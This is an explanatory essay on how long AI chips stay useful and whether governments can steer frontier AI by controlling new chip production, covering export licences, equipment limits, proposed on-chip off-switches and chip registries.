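# AI Chip Obsolescence and the Case for Controlling New Chip Production

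## Four ways to measure the life of an AI chip

AI chips are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI progress.

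Each generation of AI chips does far more computation per dollar than the one before. Some analysts conclude that old chips soon stop being competitive, so whoever controls the production of new ones controls frontier AI (the models that rank among the largest by training compute when they appear). Others reply that old chips keep running and earning money for many years, and that hardware progress may slow. They disagree partly about facts and partly because the word "life" is used loosely, since the same chip can be obsolete for one purpose and fully booked for another.

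### What an AI chip does, and how to count it

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers by running enormous amounts of data through the model. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Most of the calculations within a step don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do them at the same time. People in the field use "compute" to mean both a chip's capacity for calculation and the total amount of calculation a job requires.

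A chip's speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. The figure depends heavily on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. According to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, formats with more bits are more precise but take more storage and compute. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, at about 160 trillion operations per second in a 32-bit format, 310 trillion in 16 bits and 620 trillion in 8 bits. Developers have moved from 32 bits towards 8 or 4 over the past decade, so some of the historical gain in speed came from using less precise numbers.

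Total compute is chip speed multiplied by the number of chips and by time. Ten thousand A100s running at peak 16-bit speed for ninety days would do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, though real training runs reach only part of that speed. A smaller number of faster chips could reach the same total. So could slower chips, if there were more of them or they ran for longer. Most arguments about old hardware are about how far extra chips or time can make up for lower speed in practice.

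Adding up chips of different kinds requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of the H100, Nvidia's 2022 chip and the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. One A100 is about 0.3 H100-equivalents, and one of Google's TPUv7 chips is about 2.3. By the time Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips sold worldwide totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

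Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy. A chip has to read numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and the A100 reads about 1.6 trillion bytes per second. In the time it takes to read one byte, the chip could do nearly 400 8-bit operations, so any job that needs fewer than that per byte leaves arithmetic units idle. Generating text for a single user is such a job, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each word or part of a word it generates. Memory size matters too. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each does not fit in an A100's 40 gigabytes of memory, so the owner has to split it across several chips, which exchange results over links. These links carry about 600 gigabytes per second between A100s in the same server, but only about 25 between servers.

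*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) names memory capacity as an extremely important limit for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, and notes that standard performance models leave it out. It treats links between chips as a further bottleneck. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from the American think tank IFP, describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially a memory-heavy H100 with the same processing performance. The two chips therefore score the same in H100-equivalents, although the H200 is better for work limited by memory. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, world capacity for agentic inference grew about 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew about 2.6 times, so older chips' share of H100-equivalents probably overstates their share of the capacity for agentic work.

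Price-performance is the computation that a chip delivers per dollar of purchase price. An H100 cost about six times as much as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, but by Epoch AI's figures it does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which implies about a hundred times as much per chip. The H100 is also about three times as fast as the A100, but at 2023 prices Epoch AI's data put its price-performance only about a quarter higher. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on the GB300, a version of the next generation, Blackwell, bought more than twice the rated performance of a dollar spent on an H100. These ratios exclude the cost of electricity, buildings and networking.

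### The generations of Nvidia chips

Most of the evidence on ageing concerns Nvidia, whose chips made up over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025.

| Chip | Generation | Release |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | Pascal | 2016 |
| V100 | Volta | 2017 |
| A100 | Ampere | 2020 |
| H100 | Hopper | 2022 |
| H200 | Hopper | 2024 (announced in late 2023) |
| B200, GB200, GB300 | Blackwell | from 2024 |
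| Vera Rubin systems | Rubin | 2026 |

Epoch AI noted in the autumn of 2026 that Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin but had booked no sales of it in the quarter that ended in July.

A process node is a generation of chip-making technology, labelled with a nominal size in nanometres. The A100, for example, is made on a 7-nanometre node. Newer nodes have smaller numbers, fit more transistors into the same area, and generally let each transistor use less power.

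### One chip, four lives

**Physical life** is the time until a chip fails and nobody can repair it. The A100's physical life has a known minimum but no known maximum. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in late 2025 that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. She was rounding up, since the chip had been on sale for about five and a half years, and she speaks for the company that sells it. She was also describing only the A100s still in use, so her remark doesn't show how many have failed.

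**Economic life** is the time until running a chip no longer earns more than its cash operating cost, which is mainly power and data-center space. The purchase price does not count, because the owner has already spent it and cannot get it back by switching the chip off. An owner may therefore sensibly run a chip for years after it has become a bad buy. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the design came out.

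**Accounting life** is the period over which a chip's owner spreads its cost in the accounts, as a yearly charge called depreciation. The owner's managers choose the period in advance. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses over four years, or $5,000 over eight. The longer schedule raises profits "though nothing real has changed". The big cloud companies use five or six years. An A100, at its release price of about $15,000, costs $3,000 a year over five years or $2,500 over six, and a company that bought it at launch would have written it off by 2025 or 2026. These charges don't measure what a buyer would pay for the chip second-hand. Rajgopal treats that as a separate question, and the cost of buying the same computing capability new as another.

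**Frontier life** is the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Epoch AI, which devised the measure, counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute at publication. The median for Nvidia's V100 and later designs is about four years, and no design whose frontier life has ended exceeded four and a half. Epoch AI counts the A100 among the designs whose frontier life has ended, and its hardware records list GPT-4, published in March 2023, as trained on A100s, so the A100's frontier life must be between roughly three and four and a half years. The measure slightly overstates how long a chip is used to train frontier models, because developers publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it.

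The A100's lifespan depends on the measure used. The chip had left frontier training by the end of 2024, its earliest owners finish depreciating it at about the time of writing, and it has paying customers until 2029.

Frontier life starts when a design is released, while the other three measures start when an owner puts a particular chip to work. Buyers spent about $2.5 billion on A100s in 2023 alone, by Epoch AI's estimates, and a chip from that batch will be only about six years old in 2029. The nine years in the CoreWeave case are the age of the design. The chips under the contract may be much younger, so the case is weaker evidence for very long lives than it first appears.

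### Installed stock and new production

The installed stock is all the AI chips already built and still working. New production is the chips made in a given period and added to that stock. When production grows fast, old chips can lose their importance even if none of them break or become unprofitable.

Suppose the stock is 100 units of compute and no chip ever retires. In one scenario, production adds 150 units in the first year, and annual additions then grow 2.5-fold each year, about the rate Epoch AI finds for additions to world capacity since 2024. In the other, production adds 25 units every year.

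| Year | Stock, growing production | Share of the original 100 | Stock, level production | Share of the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 250 | 40% | 125 | 80% |
| 2 | 625 | 16% | 150 | 67% |
| 3 | about 1,560 | 6% | 175 | 57% |

This fall in share is dilution by growing production. Chips less than two years old make up 84% of the stock at the end of the second year, although every old chip still works. Epoch AI also notes that the last two years of real-world shipments would make up a large majority of all compute even if chips lasted forever, so it does not subtract retirements from its totals.

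Epoch AI estimates that Ampere chips, the A100's generation, supplied 86% of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips at the start of 2023 and 21% by the end of 2024. Their combined computing power hardly changed in those two years. Their share fell because the newer Hopper chips went from 3% of the total to 77%.

Dilution and the end of economic life both make an old chip matter less, but they have different causes. A chip becomes uneconomic when its rent falls below its cash operating cost. Dilution happens as factories produce new chips, which reduce the old chip's share of total computing power.

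### Where new chips come from

AI chip production depends on a few companies. Nearly all AI chip designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, rely on one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), most of whose plants are in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and is the chip's most expensive component. The most advanced chip plants need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest features onto silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds them. The main exception is Huawei, which lost access to TSMC because of American export controls and has its Ascend chips made through a separate supply chain. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

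A government that wants to influence new chip production can work through a handful of firms in a few friendly countries. Controls can include limits on output, sales licences, limits on chip-making equipment, or required features in new chips, all of which act before chips reach their users. After that, controlling chips means keeping track of millions of small, valuable, portable objects. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its central estimate would be about a third of China's total compute. The wide range suggests how hard it is to follow chips once they have been sold. However, Epoch AI also estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so one government already has most of it within its jurisdiction.

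If old chips soon stop mattering, whether control of new chips amounts to control of frontier AI depends partly on what "frontier" means. The term is relative and refers to the largest models of the day, so a developer trying to stay at the frontier with the original 100 units in the example above soon has only 6% of the world's compute. But training a model of a fixed size, such as one as large as the best of 2023, takes a fixed amount of compute, and the 100 units supply as much compute in the third year as they did at the start. Dilution also requires a flow of new chips. A control strict enough to stop production would stop the dilution too, and the old chips would again be all the compute there is.

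## The case for controlling new chip production

A government that wants to shape frontier AI can act on the chips already in data centers or on the chips that factories have yet to make. The argument for acting on new chips has four premises:

1. Each generation of AI chips does far more work than the one before, per dollar and per watt.
2. A developer confined to old chips therefore pays a multiple of what its rivals pay for the same computation.
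3. Developers at the frontier already spend about as much as they can raise, so a developer that has to pay the multiple drops out.
4. A few governments can decide who gets new chips, because a few firms under their laws make nearly all of them.

If all four conditions hold, whoever decides who gets new chips also decides who is at the frontier, without having to find or seize chips already sold. The argument applies even if old chips still work and make money, as long as they are a worse way of getting computation than whatever rivals are buying.

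### How a modest gap becomes a decisive one

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips purchased rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a developer that lost access to new designs and kept buying the old one at the old price would pay about 1.5 times as much as its rivals for a unit of compute after one year, 2.2 times as much after two years and 3.3 times as much after three.

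A rich company or a state could pay three times as much if the bill were otherwise fixed, but the bill is growing. Training compute for frontier models has doubled roughly every six months, which is about a fourfold rise each year, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey by a computer engineer at the University of Chester. If training runs do not get longer, a developer that buys new chips must multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year to keep up, because better chips provide the rest of the increase. A developer stuck with the old design must multiply its spending by four. If both began with a $100 million training run, after three years the first would need to spend $1.9 billion on a run and the second $6.4 billion.

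The third premise also depends on how strong competition is. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, describes AI companies that are short of chips and whose options all mean less revenue, slower progress and a weaker competitive position. Anthropic, for instance, has limited how much customers can use its Claude models at peak hours. In such a market, a company that gets more from each dollar of hardware can serve more customers, and the revenue helps pay for the next training run. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives this kind of pressure as a reason owners replace chips that still work, and puts inference on Nvidia's GB200 at four to five times the speed of the H100.

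### Where the argument began

The argument goes back to *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), which Saif Khan and Alexander Mann wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper argues that a country should care about having the newest chip factories because they make smaller transistors, which run faster and use less energy. A chip from an old factory therefore costs far more to use, and AI developers use so much computation that they can't absorb the difference.

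Khan and Mann supported this with a cost model that compares successive process nodes. For each node, it adds up what a foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) would charge and the costs of designing the chip, assembling, testing and packaging it, and powering it. The news site TechSpot reproduced the foundry part of the model in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*. The last column is the price of a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a foundry cuts chips, divided by the price of a chip.

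| Node | Foundry price per wafer | Foundry price per chip | Implied chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 | 12 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 | 22 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 | 40 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 | 71 |

Khan and Mann estimated the wafer prices from the capital a foundry uses, its other costs and its markup, and TSMC's actual prices would have varied around these estimates. Judging by the last column, the model seems to hold the amount of circuitry fixed, so an old node needs much more silicon to do the same job. Even so, a 5-nanometre chip costs $5 more to produce than a 7-nanometre one and only 28% less than one from the 16/12-nanometre node.

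Most of the advantage must therefore come from lower electricity costs. In the model, running an old-node chip can cost more than making it. Khan and Mann conclude that using older AI chips means costs and delays "at least an order of magnitude greater" than using the newest ones. CSET's companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, puts the advantage at ten times or more over a three-year life. It credits specialised design with a further factor of 10 to 1,000 over general-purpose processors, which is unrelated to a chip's age.

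A 33-fold gap between leading and trailing nodes is sometimes attributed to the same model. Neither the report's summary nor the brief includes that figure, and it would be hard to get from the nodes in the table. Foundry prices per chip in the table differ by less than half, and TechSpot reports that a 5-nanometre chip uses only 30% less power than a 7-nanometre chip of the same speed. A 33-fold gap would require comparing with factories several generations older. Tenfold is the safer figure to take from CSET's work, though it also depends on what counts as old.

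### What has changed since 2020

The brief counts any chip made at 16 nanometres or below as state of the art. That includes every Nvidia data-center chip from the P100 of 2016 onward, since TSMC made the P100 on a 16-nanometre node. CSET's tenfold gap is between modern factories and older ones, so it does not measure the kind of gap the present debate is about, such as that between an A100 and an H100.

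Process node has also become a poor guide to a chip's generation. IFP points out that TSMC makes both Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips on its 4-nanometre process. Yet the GB300, a Blackwell chip, gives more than twice the rated performance per dollar of the H100, a Hopper chip. Khan and Mann's model compares nodes, so it would show no difference between the H100 and the GB300.

The largest change is in what buyers pay. The model prices a chip at the cost of designing, making and running it, which suits a country deciding whether to build its own factories. But most AI developers buy from Nvidia, whose H100 sold for about $34,000 according to Epoch AI, compared with a few hundred dollars per chip in the foundry table. At such prices, electricity is a small part of the total cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March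 2025, had hardware costing $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts of power. Assuming electricity costs eight cents per kilowatt-hour, running Colossus at full power for three years would cost about $630 million, or 9% of the price of the hardware.

Newer chips still have an advantage after this correction, but it comes from how much computation the purchase price buys. In constant dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so Epoch AI rates it about 37 times more cost-effective. At a growth rate of 49% a year, a tenfold advantage takes nearly six years to build up.

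The change matters most for people who already own old chips, because a power bill of a few percent a year gives them little reason to switch the chips off. Khan and Mann's warning that energy costs "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels" applies poorly to today's owners. It still applies to developers that have to expand, because they must buy either new chips or more old ones at a worse rate.

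When a developer can't get more power at any reasonable price, old chips take up capacity that newer ones would use better. The computation that leading AI supercomputers do per watt has grown by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because of better chips. At that rate, a data center with a fixed power connection would get about 2.4 times as much computation from chips three years newer. If past trends continue, the leading system of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* considers the power the hardest of these to get.

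### Why chips are the input that governments can reach

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 19 researchers from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, gives the fullest defence of the fourth premise. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone with a copy of a dataset or a program can share it at almost no cost, but somebody has to make, ship and plug in each chip. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute governable. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Regulators can count chips and operations. And a small number of firms dominate several steps of a supply chain that can't expand quickly.

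The first three properties apply to old chips as well as new ones, but the fourth applies only to production, so the case for controlling new production rests mainly on it. Sastry and colleagues list several ways to use compute to govern AI, including an international register of AI chips and deliberate changes to the overall pace of AI progress, but they disagree among themselves about which of these ideas, if any, would be desirable. They warn that controls could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power in whoever holds them. They also expect some buyers to evade the rules and some countries to build their own supply chains.

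Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware among the things that could defeat compute governance, although the first premise relies on hardware progress to make old chips fall behind. Faster progress widens the gap between the newest chips and the rest, which helps a government that wants to decide who leads. But it also lowers the cost of any fixed amount of computation, which hurts a government that wants to keep a particular capability out of reach. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of training compute, each new generation of chips brings that level within reach of more people. A production control would have to tighten over time to keep the model out of reach, and Sastry and colleagues accordingly advise governments to revisit the list of controlled technologies periodically.

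### Four levers on production

Governments have gone much further with some production levers than with others.

Limits on chip output exist only as proposals. Ansari describes one that borrows from the manufacturing rules for medicines, and another that would use satellite images and electricity records to check that a chip plant had shut down. Fewer than two dozen plants could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so checking them looks manageable. The politics look much harder, since a cap would affect the customers of allied firms as well as rivals.

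Sales licences are the form of control with the longest record. In October 2022 and October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rules define a restricted chip by its performance, so they can treat chips made on the same node differently. In January 2026 BIS loosened the rules. According to IFP, American firms can now export Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China case by case, and by that month Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock.

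In terms of the four premises, that rule lets China buy a chip one generation behind the frontier and relies on that gap to keep China behind. IFP objects that the H200s are newly made. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had restarted its supply chain to meet the demand, and IFP calculates that for each unit of processing performance exported as H200s, Nvidia gives up 1.7 units it could have produced as B200s. Manufacturers can keep making an old design long after a newer one appears, so a control on only the newest designs does not cover all new production.

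Equipment controls act a step earlier, by limiting who can make chips. The main example is ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which export restrictions keep out of China. In 2020, CSET thought a concerted effort of this kind could stop China from making state-of-the-art chips for at least a decade. The restrictions set a buyer back further as each chip generation relies more heavily on the machines it lacks, but they also give the buyer a strong reason to develop its own. Ansari reports a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls speed up a rival's own innovation, while overly lax ones let it evade them. He also finds that analysts disagree about how far behind Chinese chipmakers are.

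Governments could allow a chip to be sold but require it to have built-in features that enforce rules about its use. No government yet requires an off-switch in AI chips, but some of the technology is already on sale. Under the name Intel On Demand, Intel sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs, and secure hardware that can prove which software is running.

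### What a chip could enforce

Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ones ready today are mostly administrative, such as export controls, inspections of data centers, and cloud companies' power to refuse customers. Software that checks a chip's location comes next. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Off-switches built into the hardware and tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations are further off. He considers it speculative to limit how fast chips can communicate outside an approved group, partly because developers are learning to train models over slower connections.

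*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the most detailed off-switch design. It would place thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip, each controlling a minor but essential job, such as routing data left or right. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero operations. To get more, it generates a random number and sends it through the chip's owner to an authorising body, which signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance and subtracts one for each operation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its job and the chip's results become useless.

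The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Because the licence is signed, the chip holds only a public key, so a thief who opens it finds no secret key to copy. Petrie makes each block stop by default because nobody can reliably send a shut-down signal to a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

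Ansari notes that nobody has built a working prototype of on-chip enforcement, and that Sastry and colleagues call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". The political objection may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems. Countries that import chips would be buying hardware that a foreign authority could switch off, and Ansari expects many of them to refuse. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to agree before a chip gets its licence, which would divide the power over chips but not remove the objection.

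### Why on-chip features depend most on turnover

Refusing an export licence immediately denies the buyer the chip. By contrast, a rule requiring off-switches in new chips has no effect on the day it begins, because no chip in use has one. It covers more compute only as new chips make up more of the installed stock. In the earlier example of a stock of 100 units, a rule that began at year zero would cover 84% of compute after two years if production were growing 2.5-fold a year, but only a third if production stayed level.

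The delay before the rule begins is just as important. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Work begun in late 2026 would take effect between spring 2032 and late 2034. He notes that this is about as long as chip manufacturing may stay concentrated enough for a few governments to impose the requirement.

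Some measures can be added to existing chips. Petrie earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, the low-level software that runs on a chip, using security hardware that chips already have. He calls it the fastest route but the weaker one, since a skilled attacker might defeat it at a single point. Software location checks could also work with the secure hardware in H100s. These retrofits would still need the owner's cooperation or a way to force updates on chips kept offline.

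Limits on chip production also conflict with on-chip features, because they slow the arrival of chips that carry the features and so prolong the period in which unregulated chips dominate. Even if a rule covered 94% of the world's compute, a determined developer would have good reason to collect the chips that make up the other 6%.

### What a critic must break

The case for controlling new chip production rests on several claims, any of which could be false while the others hold. If one is false, that could undermine the case for some types of control but not others.

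- **The gap between generations keeps widening.** A sales licence loses much of its force if hardware progress slows, because a developer with older chips then pays a constant multiple instead of a growing one.
- **Money cannot close the gap.** A critic can point to developers who train competitive models on more of the older or weaker chips. In December 2025, by IFP's count, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, a generation behind the newest.
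- **Leading is what matters.** Control over who is ahead does little against a danger that appears at a fixed level of compute.
- **New production soon outweighs the installed stock.** On-chip features need this more than any other lever does. Export controls can work without it if the country they target starts with few chips.
- **Chipmaking stays concentrated.** If a rival builds its own supply chain, licences and equipment controls lose their hold, and so does any rule about what a chip must contain.

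High rents for old chips do not by themselves refute any of these claims. According to CNAS, the H100 rented for more in May 2026 than it had earlier, which counts against the view that old chips quickly become worthless. But rents rise when chips are scarce, and scarcity gives more power to whoever controls the supply of new ones.

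## The case that chips already built matter as much

Rules on new production don't cover the millions of AI chips already in data centers. This may be a serious gap for three reasons. The rules may take effect too late, better algorithms may let old chips do work that once took many more of them, and chips may stay in service so long that existing ones keep supplying a large part of the world's computing capacity.

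### How soon each control takes effect

Changing the supply of chips takes years. TSMC announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 and needed about five years to start production there, and Nvidia has already published plans for chips through late 2028. The factories and designs for the next few years therefore mostly exist. If AI becomes dangerous in that time, a government that starts building factories now will be too late. If the danger is more than a decade away, rivals will have had time to build their own chip industries. Production policy therefore matters less than its supporters think, and if the danger comes soon, the outcome will depend on the chips already built.

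*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites independent experts whose median forecasts for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Some of the controls a government could use before then work much faster than others. A developer needs roughly 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to train a model on them, so refusing a chip licence affects the developer's models within about two and a half years. Equipment controls are slower. ASML has been unable to sell its most advanced lithography machines to China since 2019, and the effect on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was clear by about 2023. The table assumes the same four-year lag for a new equipment control and takes the dates for off-switches from the estimates that Ansari cites.

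| Control introduced in late 2026 | Rough date of its first large effect on AI models |
|---|---|
| Refusing sales of chips | late 2027 to spring 2029 |
| Refusing sales of chip-making equipment | 2031 or 2032 |
| Requiring off-switches in new chips | 2032 to 2034 |

The timing argument is strong against new factories, equipment limits and off-switches, but weak against sales licences. Someone who expects the danger in 2029 can reasonably dismiss equipment controls, but export controls on the chips themselves could still matter. Foreign developers can only partly avoid those controls by renting chips, because large developers mostly own their chips or have exclusive deals with cloud companies, and the US government could tell American cloud companies to turn foreign customers away.

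Today's stock of chips decides the outcome only if the danger is months away or new chips stop arriving. In the earlier example of growing production, the original chips made up 16% of all compute after two years. If the danger arrives in 2028, most of the chips involved will be built between now and then, and a licence could still stop many of them from reaching a particular buyer.

### The same capability from fewer chips

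Old chips become more useful as better model designs and training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. This reduction is called algorithmic progress. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines it with hardware progress in a simple model, p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h converts the money invested, i, into operations and f_a converts operations into model performance, p. Over time, hardware price-performance improves f_h and algorithmic progress improves f_a. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

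These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead. Suppose a dangerous capability appears once models pass a certain level. A company with a large budget gets there first, then a mid-sized firm, and eventually an individual. By then the company is usually far beyond that level. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and latecomers could catch up.

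Only f_a matters to someone who already owns a chip, since better price-performance helps only buyers of new chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likens better algorithms to having more hardware. A government that keeps new chips out of a country therefore blocks hardware progress there but not algorithmic progress.

Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips for three months today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same training will take about 33,000 of the same chips next year and 11,000 the year after. Someone who owns only about 11,000 chips could therefore train the model two years from now without buying more.

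### How fast algorithms improve

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves and got a central rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions falls 3.2-fold a year. It covers running models, not training them, and is based on a few open models over a short period. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3-fold to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has the widest range. It looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less training compute, and found reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Its authors call the method quite unreliable.

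Small users' gains from better algorithms may be much smaller than these figures. A well-known estimate puts the total gain at 22,000-fold over ten years, or 2.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gain depended heavily on the size of the training run in experiments. For runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, it could be only 20-fold over the decade, or 1.35-fold a year, which is slower than hardware progress. But an H100 can do 10¹⁶ operations in about ten seconds, and serious training runs on old chips would be far larger, so their gains probably fall between the two figures.

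| Yearly algorithmic gain | Chips for the 100,000-chip run after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | 55,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.5-fold | 44,000 | 20,000 |
| 2.5-fold | 16,000 | 2,600 |
| 3-fold | 11,000 | 1,200 |
| 7.5-fold | 1,800 | about 30 |

The gains might also change if compute became scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that algorithms may favour large runs because developers have had ever more compute. In a long shortage, developers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university labs already do to some extent. Limits on new chips would then push research towards methods that suit owners of old chips. This is speculative, since the field hasn't been through a long shortage.

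Owners of old chips also have to learn about the new methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Frontier developers' discoveries now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. But a developer with few chips doesn't always have to train from scratch. Ansari notes that it can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

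### Governing the frontier or governing a capability

How much algorithmic progress matters depends on a government's goal. If it wants to influence who has the best models, better algorithms are not a major threat to that goal, because the owners of the newest chips benefit from them too. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a developer with a fixed set of old chips falls further behind each year.

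A government can only delay the spread of a particular AI capability. Suppose an actor has a hundredth of the budget of the company that first reaches the capability, and both have the same algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the actor needs 4.2 years to reach the same capability through algorithms alone, or 3.1 years if it can also buy chips whose price-performance rises 49% a year. A control that denied it every hardware improvement would add about one year. If efficiency instead grows 1.35-fold a year, the actor needs about 15 years without better chips and under 7 with them, so the same control would add more than eight years. Controls on new chips therefore delay a fixed capability most when algorithms improve slowly, which is also when old chips are least dangerous.

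Pilz and colleagues would use the delay to prepare defences, since the large developers encounter dangerous capabilities first and can warn others. They doubt that this will work in every field. In biology, for example, even a much stronger model may not find a cure for a disease that a weaker one helped to create. Some dangerous models may also need little compute from the start. DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations to train, about a thousandth of the number used for OpenAI's GPT-3 language model in the same year.

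### Long service outside the rules

A rule that covers only new chips leaves old chips uncontrolled for as long as somebody keeps them running. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second during training. At that speed, 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's early count could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about eight days. The largest training runs have probably only recently passed that size. The eight-day figure is a best case, because the owner would have to link 150,000 chips in one place or train across several sites.

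The uncovered stock shrinks as chips fail or owners retire them. But if better algorithms triple what a chip can do each year, about two-thirds of the chips would have to leave service every year just to keep the stock's effective capacity from growing. If the yearly gain is 1.35-fold, about a quarter would have to leave, which is roughly what a fleet loses each year if its chips last four years. So if algorithms improve quickly, old chips remain a problem even if they don't last especially long.

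Other laws could still cover chips that a production rule doesn't. Most of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States, and Congress could regulate how its owners use it without any new hardware. It would be harder to regulate chips in countries that don't cooperate and chips nobody has declared.

### Registering chips and inspecting a sample

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check what large owners do with their chips. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It works in several steps:

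1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each data-center chip, starting at the factory, and update it when chips change hands or break.
2. At random moments, firmware on each chip copies the part of the AI model in its memory and stores a hash, a short code that identifies the copy.
3. The owner keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
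4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and compare the stored hashes with the owner's records.

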